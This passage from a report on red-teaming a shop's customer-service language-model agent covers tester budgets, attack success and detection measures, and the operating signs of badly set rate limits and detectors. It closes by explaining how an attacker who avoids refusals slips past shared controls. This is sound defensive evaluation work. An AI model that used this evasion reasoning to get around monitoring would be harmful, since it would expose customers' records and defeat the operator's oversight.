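The shop can give each of five testers, working separately, 50 registered accounts, 14 days and $2,000. Each tester can then send up to 140,000 messages but receive only 7,000 recognised refusals. If the second team finds that replacing an account takes two hours and $15, each ban uses up that much of the tester's time and money. The testers should receive the refund policy, since the success rate of the airline attack by Nakash and colleagues fell from 70% to 55% without the component that analyses the policy.

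The report then gives three measures, each with the budget beside it. The results in the last column are invented.

| Measure | How to count it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ASR at the stated budget | Goals that the agent's records show a tester reached, divided by all goals | Best tester 6 of 40, median tester 3 of 40 |
| Time to detection | Time from the first attempt to the first alarm that made someone act | Four testers after 9 to 70 hours, one never |
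| Honest users blocked | Accounts wrongly blocked at least once in a month, divided by active accounts | 14 of 20,000, or 0.07% |

The best tester's result matters more than the average, because attackers can share a working prompt. Six goals out of 40 is 15%, but with so few goals, the true share of similar goals could be anywhere from 6% to 30%. A report that gives time to detection should also give the number of attempts and the money lost by then. It should count an undetected tester separately, because an average over the other four would hide the miss.

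Before the test begins, the shop should decide what result it will accept. It should also repeat the test with one control switched off at a time, as Agyemang and colleagues did, to find out which controls make a difference. Recorded attacks are useful for a quick check after the settings change, but they make the controls look more effective than they are, because a real attacker would adapt to the change.

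Testing should continue after launch. The hypothetical developer in the safety case keeps its red team searching, pays outsiders who report jailbreaks and allows itself a month to fix a dangerous weakness. Clymer and colleagues concede that their argument is hard to make where a few requests can cause significant harm. At the shop, a few requests could leak customers' addresses. A rate limit can't make such a leak acceptable, so the customer-record tool should return only the logged-in customer's records.

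### Signs of a bad setting

Some mistakes appear only in daily use, and staff can look for these signs:

| Sign | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Refused messages arrive in waves after each refill | A retry storm, in which many programs retry at the same moments | Report the wait and add a random delay |
| Complaints from one office, university or phone network | Many customers share an address bucket | Enlarge that bucket and rely on account limits |
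| Alarms stay open for days, or staff close them within seconds | More alarms than people can read | Raise the threshold or add a second check |
| The same accounts reach 200 messages every day | Business software on a personal limit | Give those customers their own limit |
| The trial budget runs out every morning | An attack, or a cap set too low | Compare new accounts by card and message text |
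| Many rejected refunds but few recorded refusals | The system misses failed attempts | Record refusals in the refund tool |

A retry storm can also distort the detector's counts. A program that retries every second adds 3,600 messages an hour to an honest customer's record, so the detector should count messages that the bucket rejected separately from those that reached the agent.

Unread alarms are the most dangerous of these problems, because customers don't complain about them. The shop can test for them by staging a fake attack once a month and measuring how long staff take to respond.

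### No trial of the three controls together

No published trial seems to have tested rate limits, window detection and proof of work together against attacks on language-model agents. The detector by Yu, Guo and colleagues comes closest, but they tested it on simulated conversations, without rate limits or proof of work. Kumar and colleagues also tested a single control, to slow down agents that visit websites. HiveMind combines several controls, but to protect against accidental overload rather than attacks. Clymer and colleagues describe a combination of safeguards against deliberate misuse but don't test it.

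Without such a trial, an operator can't calculate the combined protection from separate results. If three controls each stopped half of all attacks, one attack in eight would get through if the controls failed independently, but half would get through if they all failed against the same attacks. The shop's controls are likely to share failures, because an attacker who avoids refusals stays under the refusal limit and also gives the detector less evidence. The challenge depends on the detector too, so an attacker the detector misses never has to solve a puzzle.
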